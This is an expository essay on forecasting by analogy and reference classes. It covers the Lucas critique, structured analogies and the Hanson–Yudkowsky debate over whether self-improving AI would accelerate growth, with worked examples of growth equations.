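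He thought his point was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, because forecasters kept correcting their equations for recent errors and most relations drifted slowly. But he denied that short-term success was evidence of long-term accuracy. If a coefficient drifts at random, typically by 0.01 each quarter, it will typically be 0.02 from its starting value after a year and 0.1 after 25 years. The error in next quarter's forecast stays small, but uncertainty about the distant future grows without limit.

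The Phillips curve is also the sort of historical case that Yudkowsky had been unable to think of, one in which reasoning about causes predicted better than a fitted curve. In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps reasoned from the behaviour of firms and workers that permanent inflation would not keep unemployment down. According to Lucas, the fitted curves roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation that followed but missed the unfavourable shift it led to. This is only one case, though, and economists remember it because the causal reasoning proved right.

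In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky sets the Lucas critique against the outside view. The outside view favours quantities that anybody can measure, such as the doubling time of the economy, while the Lucas critique favours quantities deep enough to stay the same when minds become faster, larger or better designed. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was extrapolating surface trends that could not continue through such a change. Hanson mainly pictured a future economy in which people run large numbers of emulated human brains. Yudkowsky thought this counted the gains from having more minds but left out the gains from better ones, so Hanson's growth estimates were bound to be too low. Hanson replied to a draft that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible, and that models usually have to leave out important things. Yudkowsky agreed, but still thought the omission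 biased the answer in a predictable direction.

Yudkowsky borrowed Lucas's general lesson but not his model. In that model, relations shift because people notice a new policy and change their expectations, and Lucas could write down which term would change and why. In a footnote, he treated technological change as a separate source of drift. A machine that redesigns itself would change growth in another way, and Yudkowsky had no equation for it comparable to Lucas's equation for the sellers. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and that it is easy to make mistakes about curves nobody can observe directly.

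### How far relations have shifted in practice

Even if a relation shifts, it may shift very little. Lucas calculated the size of the effect in one example, a tax credit for companies that invest in equipment. The standard estimate treated the credit as permanent, but companies bring purchases forward to catch a temporary one. With a cost of capital of 14% a year and equipment wearing out at 15% a year, Lucas found that a credit available for one year after an average gap of five would raise investment by about 4.5 times the standard estimate. A frequent credit that never lasted would raise it by about seven times that estimate. These ratios are calculated from theory, not measured, and Lucas expected more realistic delays to reduce them somewhat.

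During the 1970s and 1980s, Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas was attacking, rejected his critique as a general principle and used econometric studies to investigate whether, and how much, it mattered in practice. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues describe this response in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*.

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, later reviewed every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's essay and found "virtually no evidence" that empirically supported his critique. Researchers usually test the critique by finding a time when the process behind an explanatory variable changed, for example because a central bank adopted a new policy, and checking whether the relation under study changed with it. Ericsson and Irons ran this test on the demand for money in the United Kingdom and rejected the critique in that case.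 They reported that numerous other studies had rejected it for other relations.

The repeated failures to detect Lucas's effect are only weak evidence against discarding old data as soon as a cause changes, because the test can miss the effect when samples are small. *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé, 2001) showed this by applying the test to a model economy in which the effect was known to be large enough to matter.

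Rudebusch (2005), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, offered another explanation for why fitted relations had often seemed stable even though American monetary policy had changed over the previous few decades. He showed that this stability was to be expected, because the policy shifts were modest and the relations were not very sensitive to them. Surico and Lubik (2010), in *The lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, simulated a shift as large as the one the Federal Reserve had made. The shift changed the size of the random errors as well as the coefficients, and once they allowed for the changing errors, the critique did matter. Together, these studies leave Lucas's logic intact and suggest that the effect was often too small to detect with the data available.

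A deeper explanation is not guaranteed to be stable either. *Are Deep Parameters Stable?* (1999) reports tests of models used to study monetary policy. Some of the models in which people look ahead and choose sensibly, as Lucas had wanted, may be less stable than simpler, better-fitting models that only extend past behaviour. Samuel Hurtado, an economist at the Bank of Spain, examined how a standard modern model would have performed in the 1970s. He found that it would have behaved much like an old Phillips curve, with its coefficients shifting markedly after the monetary expansion early in that decade. So someone who replaces economic growth with a deeper quantity such as optimisation power still has to show that the new quantity is steadier.

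Sometimes a tiny change in a cause has an enormous effect. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team achieved in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. At k = 1.0006, the neutrons in the pile doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, and without them k would have been 0.9946. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Raising k by just over half a percent would therefore have made growth 1,200 times as fast.

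Fermi knew this because he understood how the atoms behaved. Someone who had only watched the neutron count rise would have had no reason to expect it. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing that minds resemble uranium. But the pile and Rudebusch's study together show how much the effect of a change depends on how sensitive the outcome is to it. A real change in policy barely altered the fitted relations in Rudebusch's study, while a seemingly trivial change to the uranium pile could have killed people.

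### Which differences matter

A difference between old and new cases counts against a forecast only if it affects the quantity being forecast. Replacing a laboratory's human researchers with machines changes both its electricity bill and its rate of discovery. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the machines' power use matters a great deal when forecasting the bill. The rate of discovery depends much more on how well the machines judge whether an idea is promising than on their power use.

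Philosophers have studied this rule in their work on analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes using analogies to suggest ideas from using them to justify conclusions, though it adds that the two uses are not entirely separate. Wolfgang Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, likewise separates predictive analogies from conceptual ones. Yudkowsky's uranium pile is a conceptual analogy, while Hanson's comparison with farming and industry is predictive and has to meet a higher standard.

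In the 1960s, the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse sorted the features of an analogy into three groups. Her example compares gas molecules with billiard balls. The features they share, such as moving and colliding, form the positive analogy. Features known not to be shared, such as the colours of billiard balls, form the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features not yet known to belong to either group. Predicting from an analogy means betting that one of these neutral features will turn out to be shared.

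Hanson compares the industrial revolution with the arrival of machine intelligence. In both, people reinvest part of their gains in producing more, so this feature is positive. Human brains did all the inventing in the first but would not in the second, so this feature is negative. How quickly further improvements become harder to find is neutral, since nobody has seen a machine make a long series of improvements to its own mind. The two men largely agree on the first two features, and their forecasts differ mainly because of the third.

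Counting similarities does not help much, because a hundred shared features may have nothing to do with the outcome. Hesse therefore also looked at the relations within each case, such as how the collisions of billiard balls explain the force they exert on the sides of the table. In 2010, the Canadian philosopher Paul Bartha made these relations the centre of his account. On this account, someone drawing an analogy must first explain how the shared features are connected to the result in the known case. The same connection must then be possible in the new case. A single difference defeats the analogy if it removes something the connection needs or adds something that would block it.

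By Bartha's standard, Hanson would have to explain why growth sped up in the earlier cases. If farming sped up growth because denser populations shared more ideas, then machines that exchange ideas easily might do the same, and it would not matter that they can also rewrite themselves. But the analogy fails if the speed-up depended on something only human societies have. In 2008, Yudkowsky asked Hanson very similar questions, which cannot be answered from growth rates alone. He asked why these transitions happened, why they resembled each other, and whether the same causes were still at work.

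Yudkowsky has to meet the same standard. No earlier optimiser could rewrite itself completely, which is a striking difference, but he needs to connect it to the speed of growth. His argument about faster engineers makes that connection for the time spent thinking, but not for the time spent waiting for factories and experiments.

### The extrapolator's circle

This advice risks being circular. To know that an old case is a good model for a new one, a forecaster must know that they work alike in the ways that matter. But a forecaster who already knew how the new case worked would not need the model. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

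Steel's solution is to compare only part of the mechanism. Researchers first work out, step by step, how a cause produces its effect in the model. They then check the steps where the model and the target are most likely to differ. Often they can check a late step and skip the earlier ones, because any earlier difference that matters should affect the later step. This works only if the cause has no route to the effect that bypasses the step they checked.

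His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by moulds that grow on crops such as maize and peanuts. It readily causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are very resistant to it. Scientists therefore needed to know whether rats or mice were the better guide to its effect on people. Testing it on people would be unethical, and studies of people who had eaten it were hard to interpret because many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too.

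In the liver, enzymes turn the poison into a highly reactive compound that can attach to DNA and damage it. Other enzymes can make the compound harmless before it does this. Rats, mice and humans all carry out the first step, but mice are far better than rats at the second step, which explains their resistance. Scientists studied the second step in samples of human liver, without giving anybody the poison, and found that humans lack the strong protection that mice have, so the rat was the better model for humans. Counting general similarities could not have shown this, because rats and mice are much more like each other than either is like a human.

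Steel's method avoids the circle because the scientists needed to know much less about people than they wanted to find out. It still requires access to some part of the target. Laboratories could get samples of human livers, but in 2008 nobody could take a sample from a machine that redesigned its own mind, so Hanson and Yudkowsky had to argue about the whole mechanism at once.

The method still gives some idea of where to look. Suppose again that better chips require ideas, designs, manufacturing and tests, in that order. Cleverer or faster machines would affect the first two steps most directly. A forecaster who wants to know whether chips will improve faster should count the tested improvements, because extra ideas may be held up in manufacturing.

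### Differences in composition and differences in mechanism

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim gave a mathematical answer to a related question: when can someone take a result from one population and work out what it would be in another? They call results that allow this transportable. In the simplest case, a study has measured an effect separately in each group of people, and the two populations contain these groups in different proportions. The effect in the new population is then

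new average = sum over groups of (effect measured in the group × the group's share of the new population).

Suppose a training course raises weekly output by 10 units for beginners and by 30 for experienced workers. In a factory where 80% of the workers are beginners, the average gain is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14. Another factory has 20% beginners and 80% experienced workers. Its managers can use the old figures, without a new study, to estimate an average gain of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 rather than 14.

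Suppose the second factory also uses different machines, and on these the course gives experienced workers only 5 units. The average gain is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. The managers can't work out from the first study, however large it was, whether to expect 26 or 6, because the course now works differently for one of the groups. They need new evidence, but a small amount may be enough. If they have good reason to think beginners gain as much from the course on the new machines, they can run a small trial with experienced workers and keep the old figure for beginners.

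Correcting for the wrong difference can also make a forecast worse. A third factory might have the same machines and the same 80/20 mix as the first. In the first factory, all the experienced workers hold a certain certificate and nobody else does, but the third factory gives it to everyone. Someone who adjusts the old results by the share of workers with certificates will predict a gain of 30, but the true gain is still 14. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore ask forecasters to draw a diagram of the causes and mark where the populations differ before they adjust anything.

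Hanson's emulations are roughly a difference in composition, because an emulated brain is a familiar kind of worker and the new economy would have far more of them. But the sum above assumes that one worker's gain does not depend on how many others there are. That assumption could fail if, for example, a thousand copies of one engineer all had the same idea.

Yudkowsky's better-designed minds are more like a group that the old study never included. Suppose that a workforce is 40% beginners, 10% experienced workers and 50% newcomers whose average gain, u, is unknown. The average gain for the whole workforce is 4 + 3 + 0.5u. We can calculate the 7 from the old data, but not u. If we have good reason to think that the newcomers gain at least as much as experienced workers, u is at least 30 and the overall average is at least 22. A lower limit with no upper one is about as much as a weak inside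 view can provide. But if the newcomers spend most of their time waiting for the same slow machines as everybody else, u might be only 5, and the overall average would be 9.5, less than in the original factory.

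## Choosing categories and reference classes

A manager who applies one factory's training results to another must first sort the workers into groups, and sorting them by certificate instead of experience gives the wrong answer. Hanson and Yudkowsky faced the same difficulty when they disagreed about whether farming, industry and a machine that redesigns its own mind belong in one group. In late 2008 they spent several posts arguing about where such groupings should come from.

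### Hanson's case for tested categories

In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson used a hammer to explain why he judged categories by their purpose. To work out how much energy a hammer delivers, we need only its length, the mass of its head and the share of energy lost to recoil. To tell whether it is comfortable to hold, we need the thickness and grip of the handle and how well it absorbs shock. The hammer's length and conductivity matter in a thunderstorm, and its texture and colours matter on a living-room wall.

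Hanson concluded that no feature is deep or superficial in itself. If a hammer has the same texture and colours as a mask, that similarity does not help predict how hard the hammer is to carry in a toolkit, but it is what a decorator needs to know. He thought the same applied to machine minds. They would differ in detail from everything before them, but earlier cases could still be informative.

Nobody in the debate denied that different purposes need different categories. Hammers are easy to categorise because people have used them since before recorded history and know which features matter for which job. But Hanson and Yudkowsky could not agree on which features matter for the speed of machine self-improvement.

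Two weeks later, in "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson argued that new theories and categories should be shown to work on familiar cases before anyone used them on the distant future, because he thought they were far too easy to make up. Companies sometimes asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted the method should test it alongside other forecasting methods on topics that produce many similar forecasts in a short time. Likewise, somebody who explains the vast voids in the distant universe by a new kind of matter should first look for that matter close to home.

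Hanson argued in 2013 that economists had the best-tested categories for broad growth in capability. He said that other fields that study growth usually deal with far more limited systems, whereas economists study how whole societies get better at achieving everything they value. He recommended going through many formal growth models and their applications, and noting what seems to speed up or slow down each kind of growth, and under which conditions. A forecaster would have a reasonable basis for saying how closely a self-improving AI resembles earlier cases only after doing this. He accepted that once people had seen substantial self-improvement by AI, that evidence could in turn inform models of growth.

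A category that many researchers have used for decades has had more chances to fail than a new one. But researchers can only test a category over a limited range of conditions. A household thermometer may be right every day for thirty years and still be useless in a kiln. All the economies that economists have measured ran on human brains, a condition that Yudkowsky expected to change.

### Yudkowsky's replies

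Hanson had said that the difficulty of carrying a hammer in a toolkit depends on its volume and mass. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky pointed out that shape matters too, since a thin pin ten feet long has very little volume but would be a great nuisance to carry. He thought people accept this at once because they imagine trying to fit the pin into the toolkit. They find the relevant features by reasoning about causes, and then form the category. So anyone who groups AI with farming has already taken an inside view, even if the resulting forecast looks like an outside one.

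Yudkowsky also described two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. One is to note that it killed other people who drank it. The other is to work out, from the chemistry of his body and the poison, that it will disrupt the signals from his nerves to his muscles. Only the second method could have been used to predict the first death from hemlock. Readers of the post complained that the example was loaded, and one asked how much Yudkowsky thought he knew about the mechanics of what he was analysing. The question was fair, because in 2008 nobody understood minds as well as biochemists understand poisons.

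Yudkowsky's sharpest complaint was about how Hanson had picked his cases. Hanson had said that he thought of the major transitions in history as sudden speed-ups in growth, and Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson really wanted to rest his argument on that. He thought that using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came very close to assuming the conclusion.

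A group of events chosen by how they turned out can't show how likely that outcome was. Suppose a doctor studies only patients who recovered and finds that they all drank tea. The doctor can't estimate a tea drinker's chance of recovering, because the study leaves out tea drinkers who died. Similarly, a list of growth speed-ups can suggest what happens during a speed-up, but it can't show how likely a given novelty is to cause one.

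Hanson had an answer to part of this. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's own scenario involves a sudden speed-up caused by an expanded feedback channel, so he could take the speed-up as given and ask what usually goes with one. In 2013 he wrote that the gains had spread more equally with each of the last three speed-ups, which counts against a single machine taking all the gains. To judge how likely a speed-up was, he relied on his count of dozens of new factors and only three speed-ups.

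The dozens of factors do supply the missing failures, but the resulting rate depends on how finely one divides them. Three speed-ups among 36 factors is one in 12, while three among 300 is one in 100. There is no agreed rule for deciding whether writing, for example, is one factor or ten.

Yudkowsky tested Hanson's rule by asking how Hanson would have dealt with the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas that somebody could have tested beforehand. Hanson replied that it was very hard to say what evidence a forecaster at the time would have had, and that some possible forecasters might not have had enough to do a decent job. This is a large concession, since the arrival of humans is one of his own three speed-ups. But it doesn't follow that untested ideas would have served the forecaster any better, so Hanson's rule could still be the best one available even if it fails on the hardest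 cases.

### How little a good fit proves

In "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky argued that a category can fit past data without the data having tested much of it. He took his example from the growth economics that Hanson had recommended. In one influential account, people produce new ideas by combining old ones. With N ideas taken three at a time, there are

N! / (3! × (N − 3)!)

possible combinations. That is 161,700 for 100 ideas and about 1.3 million for 200. There are soon far more combinations than anyone could explore, so the pace of progress depends on the number of explorers. Yudkowsky noticed that the model makes use only of this last step. Any other story in which there are more ideas than people to pursue them would fit the record equally well, so the record has not tested the claim about combinations at all.

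He thought Moore's law had the same weakness. The record fits his view that progress depends on how much thinking the engineers do. But the curve would look the same if chips improved simply with time, or if spending on research and factories rose even faster but brought diminishing returns.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky thought this made growth economics useless, or only no better than his own categories. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky's claims were no better tested. Yudkowsky had argued that natural selection did not run into diminishing returns on brain size, partly because a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times. Hanson thought this was far from enough evidence, and asked whether the claim came from published research or was a new result.

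Yudkowsky then asked Hanson whether chips would have kept improving on the same schedule if the computers of 1970 had been able to run a researcher as capable as a human, and which tested category supported that answer. Hanson referred him to a growth model Hanson had developed, in which computers can do workers' jobs and productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky read it and objected that it made workers cheaper but never faster. He asked how many new assumptions somebody could add to a standard model before it counted as untested, and whether Hanson would accept a model of faster researchers that added no more assumptions than his own.

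Hanson explained that economists' simplest models have a single quantity of labour, which combines how many people work, for how long, how fast they think and how well trained they are. Yudkowsky thought this hid the important part. With chips 100 times as fast, a laboratory could run the same researchers at 100 times the speed, run 100 times as many researchers, or do a mixture of both. The laboratory would choose whatever works best, so it must gain at least as much as it would from speed alone. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of research workers separately.

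By then the two men had moved from arguing about whether AI is "like" farming to discussing how research output varies with the speed and number of researchers, which other people could try to measure.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky, in a remark Hanson quotes, used "reference class tennis" to describe arguments in which each person insists on a different comparison. His examples were that Hanson compares AI with farming and industry, Kurzweil compares it with other things that improve at the rate of Moore's law, and Perry Metzger expected evolution and its cruelty to continue as long as the laws of physics apply. Yudkowsky preferred his conversations with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which one of them would suggest a particular plan and they would discuss how it would work.

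The choice of class matters because different classes give very different forecasts. Hanson's class, past growth modes, gives the most specific one, an economy that doubles every week to every month. In the 2008 post where he made this forecast, which Yudkowsky quotes, he added that the transition would take a few years at most and would be substantially overdue if it had not happened within a century. His 2013 claim was more modest. He said that past events of this kind give a useful but weak starting estimate, and that no hidden law forces them to have the same causes or to arrive on schedule.

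Someone who puts AI in the same reference class as Moore's law expects steady progress with no sudden break. This still predicts large change, since doubling every 18 months gives a factor of about a million in 30 years. But it excludes a jump in the growth rate when machines take over the research.

The origin of life suggests nearly the opposite. In an essay in the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection, Yudkowsky describes a universe in which stars that burned longer or brighter did not pass those traits on to other stars. Then a molecule formed that could copy itself. If it had one chance in 10^30 of forming by accident, and made ten billion copies, the chance of finding one rose to one in 10^20. Yudkowsky thought the copying errors mattered much more than the number of copies. Some faulty copies were better at copying themselves, and errors in copying those produced even better ones. An observer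 of the previous nine billion years would have had no reason to expect animals such as squirrels.

This class would lead one to expect an enormous change that starts in one place and can't be predicted from any earlier trend. But the class has only one member, so one can't estimate a rate or a date from it. Hanson said he disagreed with nothing important in Yudkowsky's history of life, but this did not bring him any closer to Yudkowsky's view of AI.

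Sceptics often prefer to compare forecasts of superintelligence with the many failed prophecies that a new world, good or bad, was about to begin. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success after n failures and no successes at 1/(n + 2), so 200 failed prophecies would give the next one a chance of about 0.5%. But this class groups forecasts by how they sound, regardless of the reasons behind them. Someone using it in 1940 would have dismissed the physicists who thought an atomic bomb might be possible. It also can't contain a correct prophecy of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record one.

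In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use another reference class. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and organisations took a long time to adapt. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects of AI to be large but slow. Their comparisons bear most directly on how quickly people adopt a technology. They are consistent with AI improving very quickly inside a laboratory while most businesses take years to make use of it.

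People can also apply a reference class too widely because it has recently succeeded. In "Whither Manufacturing?", Hanson recalled that many people in the 1970s expected everyone to share a few huge computers, since computing was cheaper on big machines. They had overlooked the trouble of administering shared machines, which people avoided by buying personal computers. Hanson suspected that enthusiasts for home factories had then overgeneralised from the personal computer, assuming that everything else would also become small and local.

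### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person's chance of dying within ten years depends on which group we look up in the mortality tables, and everyone belongs to many groups. We may know the death rates for two groups and still know very little about someone who is in both. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 smokers and 40 of 1,000 long-distance runners died during the period, and that 50 people belonged to both groups. Anywhere from 0 to 40 of those 50 could have died, so the death rate for smoking runners could be anything from 0% to 80%.

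In a 2007 paper, "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too", the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that versions of the problem affect the other main accounts of probability as well as the one that defines it as a frequency. His remedy is to treat conditional probabilities, such as the chance of death given that one smokes, as the basic kind. A person can then have one chance of death as a smoker and another as a runner without contradiction. But somebody deciding whether to buy life insurance still has to know which of these chances to act on.

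Common advice is to use the narrowest reference class that has good figures. An insurer could collect figures on runners who smoke, but no machine has yet been able to redesign every part of its own mind, so that class is empty. Each wider class includes cases that somebody will call irrelevant.

Yudkowsky suspected that when a category covered such different things, someone with a different view of the causes would often propose a rival category. This could serve as a test. If sensible people disagree about the "obvious" class, the new case probably differs too much from the old ones for an outside view.

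The diagnostic has some value, since hardly anyone argues about which past Christmases to compare with this one. But buyers and sellers often disagree about which houses are comparable because they want different prices, and recent sales are still a good guide to what a house will fetch. Agreement is not much reassurance either. Yudkowsky himself mentioned financial models that were standard in their industry and made no allowance for falling house prices. Everyone who used them may have been looking at the same good years.

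It seems better to ask how much the rival classes' forecasts differ. If one person's preferred class gives 8% and another's gives 10%, they can still make the same plans without agreeing on the class. For AI, though, the proposed classes give forecasts that range from no transformation to an economy that doubles every week.

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky suggested a way to stop choosing between historical curves. He argued that the different growth curves in the record are all real, so they can't be competing accounts of one grand curve and must show how progress responds to different kinds of investment. For example, one could describe how chess programs improve with computing power and with engineers' hours, as well as over time. A model that fitted all the curves would make most disputes over which reference class to use unnecessary. Yudkowsky did not claim to have such a model and proposed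 it as a project for other researchers.

### Experiments on forecasting by analogy

People who use analogies informally tend to stop at the first one that suits them. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine, officials relied on a single comparison, with the British port of Milford Haven. Critics noted in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

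Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a more careful procedure on eight real conflicts, most of which they had disguised. Their working paper of the same title (Green and Armstrong, 2004) sets out the steps. Experts read a description of the conflict and listed as many similar cases as they could. For each case, they noted similarities and differences, rated the overall similarity from 0 to 10, and chose the option from a list that best matched the outcome. Green and Armstrong then took the outcome of the highest-rated case as the expert's forecast. They did this themselves, rather than asking the experts to, because they thought people were better at supplying information than at combining it.

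Other experts simply chose the outcome they thought most likely. Averaged over the eight conflicts, they were right 32% of the time, against 28% for choosing at random. Experts who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time.

| Conflict | Random choice (%) | Unaided experts (%) | Structured analogies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists' sit-in at a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
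| Sports players' pay claim | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Investment in new manufacturing plants | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Dispute between two countries over water | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |

Most of the gain comes from the players' pay claim and the water dispute. Without those two, the averages are about 31% for unaided experts and 36% for structured analogies. The researchers also didn't assign experts to the methods at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In the telephone takeover, both methods did worse than guessing. The experts recalled cases that pointed to the wrong answer, and writing them down carefully didn't help much.

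Forecasts from experts who listed at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* later gave 60% as the accuracy of structured analogies, without mentioning that the figure applied only to these experts.

Green and Armstrong found little earlier evidence. In a study of sales promotions for two products, a formal method of forecasting from past cases was no more accurate than an expert buyer. In another study, 123 people estimated how long a computer assignment would take them, and those who first recalled similar tasks were twice as likely to finish within their estimate.

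Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer tested similar ideas on investors and films in a 2012 paper. They asked private-equity investors to forecast the return on a current project and then to think of comparable past ones. The investors generally expected a higher return from the current project than the comparable ones had earned. For films, they found that a broad set of earlier releases, weighted by similarity, predicted revenue better than one or two films recalled from memory.

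These results support using several cases and a fixed way of combining them, but they do not show that the method works for something unprecedented. Strikes, takeovers and films are common, and the experts in the conflict study chose from three to six listed outcomes. Even so, in 44 of 141 attempts, experts whom Green and Armstrong asked for similar cases could not think of any. The best results came from people with direct experience of the closest case, and nobody alive experienced the arrival of farming.

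### Mixing several classes

A forecaster who can't choose one class can use several and give each a weight. Suppose the event in question is a very sudden rise in machine capability. It never happened in one class of cases, happened in 10% of another, and happened in 50% of a third. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the forecast is

0.3 × 0% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 15%.

Someone else gives the same classes weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and gets

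0.2 × 0% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 28%.

The two forecasters agree about every past case but still differ by 13 percentage points, so their dispute is now about the weights. They can calculate how much each change in weight affects the forecast. For example, moving 0.1 of the weight from the 10% class to the 50% class adds four points. A forecast below 1% requires giving the 50% class a weight of less than 0.02, and anyone making that forecast has to explain why the class deserves so little.

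Even a model given little weight can matter a great deal if it predicts an extreme outcome. In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", Hanson imagined a company that considers many models of demand for its product. In nearly all of them, either demand grows slowly and investors lose most of their million dollars, or it grows so fast that profits soon reach billions. The company argues that even a 0.1% chance of fast growth makes it a great investment. A 0.1% chance of a $2 billion profit would be worth $2 million.

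Yudkowsky claimed that self-improving AI would either stall or grow explosively. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments ever return billions. He argued that the weight given to fast growth should depend on how often it happens, even if it occurs in half of the models one can imagine. Yudkowsky could reply that ordinary investments are the wrong reference class, which would restart the argument over which class to use.

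It would help if people rated similarity before they knew how the cases turned out. Green and Armstrong's experts supplied their own cases, so they may have known the endings when they rated them. Instead, one person could collect the cases, another remove the endings, and a third rate what was left. This is difficult with famous events, since most people will recognise farming even from a vague description. Green and Armstrong disguised their conflicts but still had to discard eight responses from experts who recognised them.

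Weighting people's views by how confident they are would probably not help. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), unaided experts did little better than novices on the same eight conflicts. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 28% of the high-confidence forecasts in that study were right, compared with 41% of the low-confidence ones.

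Forecasters can also adjust the weights in response to events. Suppose the people who gave 15% agree that a certain milestone has a 5% chance of arriving within the next year if the first class is the right guide, 20% if the second is, and 60% if the third is. Multiplying each weight by the matching chance gives 0.015, 0.1 and 0.12. If the milestone arrives, they divide these by their total to get new weights of about 0.06, 0.43 and 0.51, and the forecast doubles to about 30%. If it doesn't arrive, the same method lowers the forecast to about 10%.

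This only works if people commit themselves beforehand. In December 2008, in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky listed several developments that, by his analysis, shouldn't happen. In one of them, programmers take an AI that does little self-modification and push it to roughly human level, then to the level of a very smart human, and then somewhat beyond, while its intelligence keeps rising smoothly without an intelligence explosion.

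## What self-modification does to the equations of growth

Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI either to stall or to grow explosively. The outcome depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next. Expressed as an equation, this relationship has a threshold between the two outcomes, and researchers can try to measure which side of it AI is on.

### Reinvested interest

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, describes a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. After a lecture on compound interest, the friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 too. Total earnings after t years go from $100,000 × t to $100,500 × t, which is still linear, because the friend has used past earnings to raise future earnings only once.

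Repeated reinvestment changes the shape of the line. If the friend holds $100,000 of bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, the holding grows by 0.8 × 5% = 4% a year:

holding after t years = $100,000 × 1.04^t.

Money invested at 4% a year doubles about every 18 years if the interest is reinvested, because the interest then earns interest of its own. To find out whether someone has such a loop, Yudkowsky suggests unexpectedly giving them $10,000. Someone who invests half of any money they find will be better at earning money afterwards, while someone who buys exactly $100 of bonds every year, whatever happens, will not.

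A loop does not guarantee fast growth. Someone who reinvests only 0.1% of the interest has the same loop as the friend, but their holding grows by 0.005% a year and takes nearly 14,000 years to double. A forecaster therefore needs to know how strong a loop is as well as whether it exists.

### Computers that design computers

Chip engineers already design chips on computers, so one could argue that Moore's law has a loop of this kind. Yudkowsky tested the idea by imagining that Intel's engineers had to work on computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He guessed that the doubling time would change from 18 months to 19 in the first case and 17 in the second. A reader objected that engineers could not simulate modern chips on such old machines, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many of them together, though neither had figures from Intel.

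He then supposed that the researchers were themselves software running on the chips they designed. Each doubling of speed would still take 18 months by their own clock, but that clock would keep getting faster. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky gives the naive sum:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months.

After 36 months the chips would be infinitely fast. This figure assumes that the researchers move to faster chips only at the end of each doubling. If they sped up continuously, they would reach that point after 18 / ln 2 months, or about 26. Chips from six doublings ahead would make these researchers progress 64 times as fast, whereas Yudkowsky expected similar chips to save Intel's human engineers only about one month in 18.

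Yudkowsky did not believe the 36-month figure. Known physics does not allow infinite computation in a finite time, and the example assumes that robots, sensors, factories and customers all speed up along with the chips. It also involves faster minds but not better ones, so he thought it left out the most interesting part of an intelligence explosion. He drew from it only a loose prediction that progress would speed up. Even a long technical obstacle might not matter much. If researchers running at 100 times human speed were stuck for ten years of their own time, the delay would last about five weeks in calendar time.

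In the comments on the 2008 essay, Hanson pointed out that the word "recursive" is ambiguous. If it means accelerating growth, nobody has yet shown that researchers who speed themselves up are recursive. If it means a loop of factors that encourage one another, these researchers are recursive, but some such loops do not accelerate growth. Yudkowsky replied that he used "adding a recursion" to mean replacing a formula for output over time, y = F(t), with one in which output determines its own rate of increase, dy/dt = F(y). He conceded that this does not always cause an explosion, and that with diminishing returns the recursive version would be slower than the original.

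He seems to have conceded too much. Suppose output grows as the square root of time. Under his rule, dy/dt = √y, and output that starts near zero grows as t²/4. It is lower than the square-root curve at first but overtakes it after about 2.5 units of time. Diminishing returns do not cancel the benefit of the loop here, but they prevent an explosion, because each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before.

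### The research equation

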